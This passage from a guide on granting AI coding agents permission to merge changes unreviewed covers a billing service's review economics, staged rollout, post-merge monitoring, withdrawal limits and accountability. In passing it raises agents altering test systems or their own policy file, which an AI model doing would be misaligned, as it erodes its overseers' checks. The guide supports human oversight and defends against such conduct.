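| Removing unused code | Later | Code that seems unused may run only when the accounts close |
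| Updates of outside libraries | Later, after a delay | A new version may be faulty or malicious |
| Tax, refunds and payments | No | Faults stay hidden and reach customers |
| Database structure, access rights and the merging rules themselves | No | A mistake can destroy data or remove the other limits |

Documentation for customers needs more care than internal notes. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's documentation wrongly implied that a certain key could retrieve usage data. An agent corrected it, a documentation reviewer approved the change, and the fix was merged the same evening. A similar mistake in instructions for filing taxes could cost customers money.

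Vercel treats changes to tests as low-risk, but Meta bars any runbook with "test" in its name from automatic merging, so that agents don't change the testing system without a person's knowledge.

### Widening permission in stages

1. **Group the changes.** The team can reuse the grouping by reach and reversibility from its review rules. A model can help but shouldn't decide alone. Vercel's classifier marks 93 percent of changes that affect data integrity as high-risk. If it missed the other 7 percent at the billing service, where six changes a month need deep review, about five such changes a year would merge unseen. Vercel therefore also has fixed rules that send protected files and very large changes to a person.
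2. **Run the agent on past tickets.** The team uses the method described earlier for solved tickets and drops any class in which the agent makes serious mistakes.
3. **Let the agent propose only.** For each pull request, the reviewer records whether they stopped a fault that the automatic checks had missed. Vercel's classifier labelled changes silently for about three weeks while the team corrected it, and then showed its labels to engineers before it could approve anything.
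4. **Open one class.** The agent may merge that class in one repository, and everything else still needs a person. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* warns that GitHub can count a bot's approval towards the required number, so the settings must demand approval from the people responsible for the code.
5. **Widen or withdraw by limits fixed in advance.** Vercel would have ended its experiment if more than 5.1 percent of changes needed reverting, three times the usual rate, or if there were more than 7.2 rollbacks a week, or if the team turned against it. Limits set afterwards are easy to adjust to whatever happened.

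One programmer's log supports adding a second model to the automatic checks. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, paddo (2026) describes having another model review 51 changes that Claude had already passed. That model reported a serious bug in 29 of them. If false alarms were as common as in *CodeReviewBench*, about 18 of those bugs were real.

### When dropping review pays

Suppose a review takes 15 minutes and a fault that gets past it costs 20 hours. Review pays for itself if it stops a fault often enough:

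$$p^* = \frac{\text{cost of a review}}{\text{cost of an escaped fault}} = \frac{0.25\ \text{hours}}{20\ \text{hours}} = 1.25\%$$

Dropping review saves time on average if it would have stopped a fault in fewer than 1.25 percent of changes. If waiting for each review also causes ten minutes of extra work elsewhere, the break-even rate rises to 2.1 percent.

Whether a change needs review depends on how often review would stop a fault, and that depends partly on the reviewer. Suppose the agent gets 19 percent of short tickets wrong, as the curve fitted to OpenAI's October figures suggests, and the automatic checks catch four-fifths of those. Then 3.8 percent of changes reach the reviewer with a fault. Reviewing 100 changes takes 25 hours, and a reviewer who catches half of the remaining faults saves 38 hours. One who catches a quarter saves only 19, so dropping the review looks sensible even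 though the changes are just as likely to be faulty. A team in that position should first try to improve the review, and it can plant known faults to measure how many the reviewer catches.

To show that the rate is below 1.25 percent, the team needs a long run of reviews that find nothing. If the true rate is p, the chance of n such reviews in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives a simple rule:

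$$n \approx \frac{3}{p} = \frac{3}{0.0125} = 240$$

At 24 short tickets a month, this takes ten months. If reviewers catch one fault, the team needs about 380 changes, or 16 months. A class with only eight changes a month would need two and a half years, even if reviewers found no faults.

The numbers depend on how long a fault takes to correct. The tax row is based on the assumption that a fault affects 6,000 invoices and that each invoice takes five minutes to correct.

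| Kind of change | Review | Cost of a fault | Break-even | Clean changes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal wording | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 33% | 8 |
| Ordinary short fix | 15 minutes | 20 hours | 1.25% | 240 |
| Tax rounding | 2 hours | 500 hours | 0.4% | 750 |

The billing service could start letting wording changes through without approval within weeks. Waiting to do the same for tax changes isn't practical, because reviewing the required 750 would take more than ten years at six deep reviews a month.

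Past tickets can shorten the wait because the agent can attempt 240 of them in days. The later history of the code also helps reviewers see which requirements mattered. The agent's changes have to pass the same automatic checks as live ones, and the team should still watch perhaps 40 new tickets in case the work has changed. Reviewing 240 old tickets takes 60 hours, though, and dropping review saves only six hours a month.

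The count has to restart with each new model, because even a model that is better on average may fail on tickets that the old one handled. Ona treats swapping the model as a material change to its policy. Anthropic released three Opus models between May and September 2026, so ten months is longer than many teams keep a model. If the billing service's team spent 60 hours testing each new model, it would never recover the time, but a team with ten times as many similar tickets would recover it in a month.

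At these costs, the billing service should keep a person on ordinary fixes and drop approval only where a fault is cheap.

### When a rare fault is ruinous

A rare but severe fault can make review worthwhile even when the usual fault would not. Suppose review stops a fault in 0.5 percent of changes, and each fault usually causes a loss of 20 hours. That rate is well below the break-even. But if one in 50 of these faults sends customers' bank details to strangers and causes a loss of 10,000 hours, the average loss rises to about 220 hours. The break-even then drops to 0.11 percent, and each 15-minute review saves more than an hour on average.

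The team would probably never learn this from its record, because the chance of seeing even one of the ruinous faults in 240 changes is about 2 percent. Some losses would also put the company out of business, and savings on other changes can't make up for that.

Such a fault can come from an ordinary-looking change. Bates gives the example of a job that looks for inactive users and sends three facts about each to an outside service. The object it sends also contains their names and email addresses, and the service stores everything it receives. The code is tidy and the tests pass. Customer.io's reviewing agent noticed the problem, but a team shouldn't count on that always happening. The team should exclude a class of changes from unattended merging if the code can reach bank details, payments or sent invoices, even if that class has a clean record.

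### What to watch after the merge

Once people stop reviewing a class of changes before merging, the team no longer sees which faults reviewers would have stopped. It can still estimate this by reviewing a random fifth of the changes after they merge, which takes a little over an hour a month for 24 changes. The limits in the table are starting values for the billing service.

| What to count | When to act |
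|---|---|
| Reverted changes, and fixes to the same lines within 30 days | Two in the last 100 changes |
| Faults that users found before the team did | Any that affected an invoice |
| Earlier tests that now fail on the main version | Any that a rerun confirms |
| Typical size of a change | Twice the size at the start |
| Duplicated code | A steady rise over three months |
| Reopened tickets | More than under human approval |
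| Staff who can explain the code without an agent | Fewer than two for any part |

The Claude Code team tracks incidents as well as reverts. According to @IT, the team takes a rise in both as a sign that the human work has only moved elsewhere. Kam's team also tracks re-prompts, which are times when someone has to give an agent its instructions again.

Increasingly large changes and duplicated code warrant a closer look rather than an immediate stop, because experiments have found little connection between these measures and later failures. People reviewing a sample of changes may still find large ones harder to follow.

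The loss of understanding takes longest to show. Adams and colleagues found that automatic review currently causes little loss of shared knowledge at Meta, because the changes it handles differ from those that people usually discuss, but they warn that this may change as it covers more code. The billing team could ask a different developer each quarter to trace a refund from the request to the accounts without an agent's help. A team in which nobody can do this couldn't take over if it had to withdraw the agent.

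### When to withdraw permission

If even one automatically merged change causes harm the team can't undo, such as sending a wrong invoice, the team should stop automatic merging for that class of changes the same day. The class was supposed to exclude changes that could cause such harm, so either the changes were grouped wrongly or a technical limit failed.

For smaller faults, percentage limits work badly for a small team. With 24 changes a month, two reverts exceed Vercel's limit of 5.1 percent. Meta's 60-day record doesn't suit a small team either, because Meta allows some runbooks up to 2,000 changes a day. At the billing service, 60 clean days cover about 48 changes, so the true fault rate could still be 6 percent.

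Two faults in the last 100 changes is a more useful limit. Over 100 changes, it gives a false alarm about 9 percent of the time if the true fault rate is still 0.5 percent, and detects a rise to 3 percent about 81 percent of the time. When a class of changes reaches the limit, a program should return it to proposals only, without waiting for a meeting, and restart the count of clean changes.

### Who answers for an unattended change

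Many companies make the person who ships a change responsible for it. At Intercom, the engineer watches the change go live and must be ready to roll it back, even if an agent approved it. The Claude Code team's rule is "You land it, you own it". These rules work as long as a person starts the change. But The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) reports that, with the right settings, a pull request can now merge without human involvement. If an agent also opened the pull request, no person landed the change, so these rules make nobody responsible for it.

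Responsibility then tends to pass to people higher up in the company. In a survey by the software company CloudBees, described in *When AI-generated code breaks production, can you trace who approved it?* (2026), 46 percent of technology leaders said that failures of AI-written code were the responsibility of the chief technology officer or head of engineering. GitLab's *How to govern agentic AI, MCPs, and AI code assistants* (2026) likewise tells companies that they remain accountable for whatever goes into their code. These answers still leave the billing team without a specific person to call.

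Photoroom's *Senior Claude reviewer is not a good use of engineering talent* argues that people can answer only for decisions they were able to shape. For unattended changes, that decision is whether to grant permission, so the person who grants it for a class of changes should answer for every change in that class and be able to narrow the class, change the checks or withdraw the permission. The on-call engineer is responsible for responding to a fault by rolling back the change and telling the owner. The policy file should name both roles, the model it covers and the date the permission expires, and no agent may merge a change to that file.

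Auditors may require a person to approve changes. Ona has a person merge them partly to satisfy SOC 2, a widely used audit of how companies protect customers' data. Vercel interprets SOC 2 as requiring a documented and consistent approval process, which a machine can carry out. Intercom consulted its auditors about SOC 2 and ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI systems, before it expanded automatic approval. The billing company should ask its own auditor before it lets the first class of changes through without human approval, because its invoices also feed into its financial reports.
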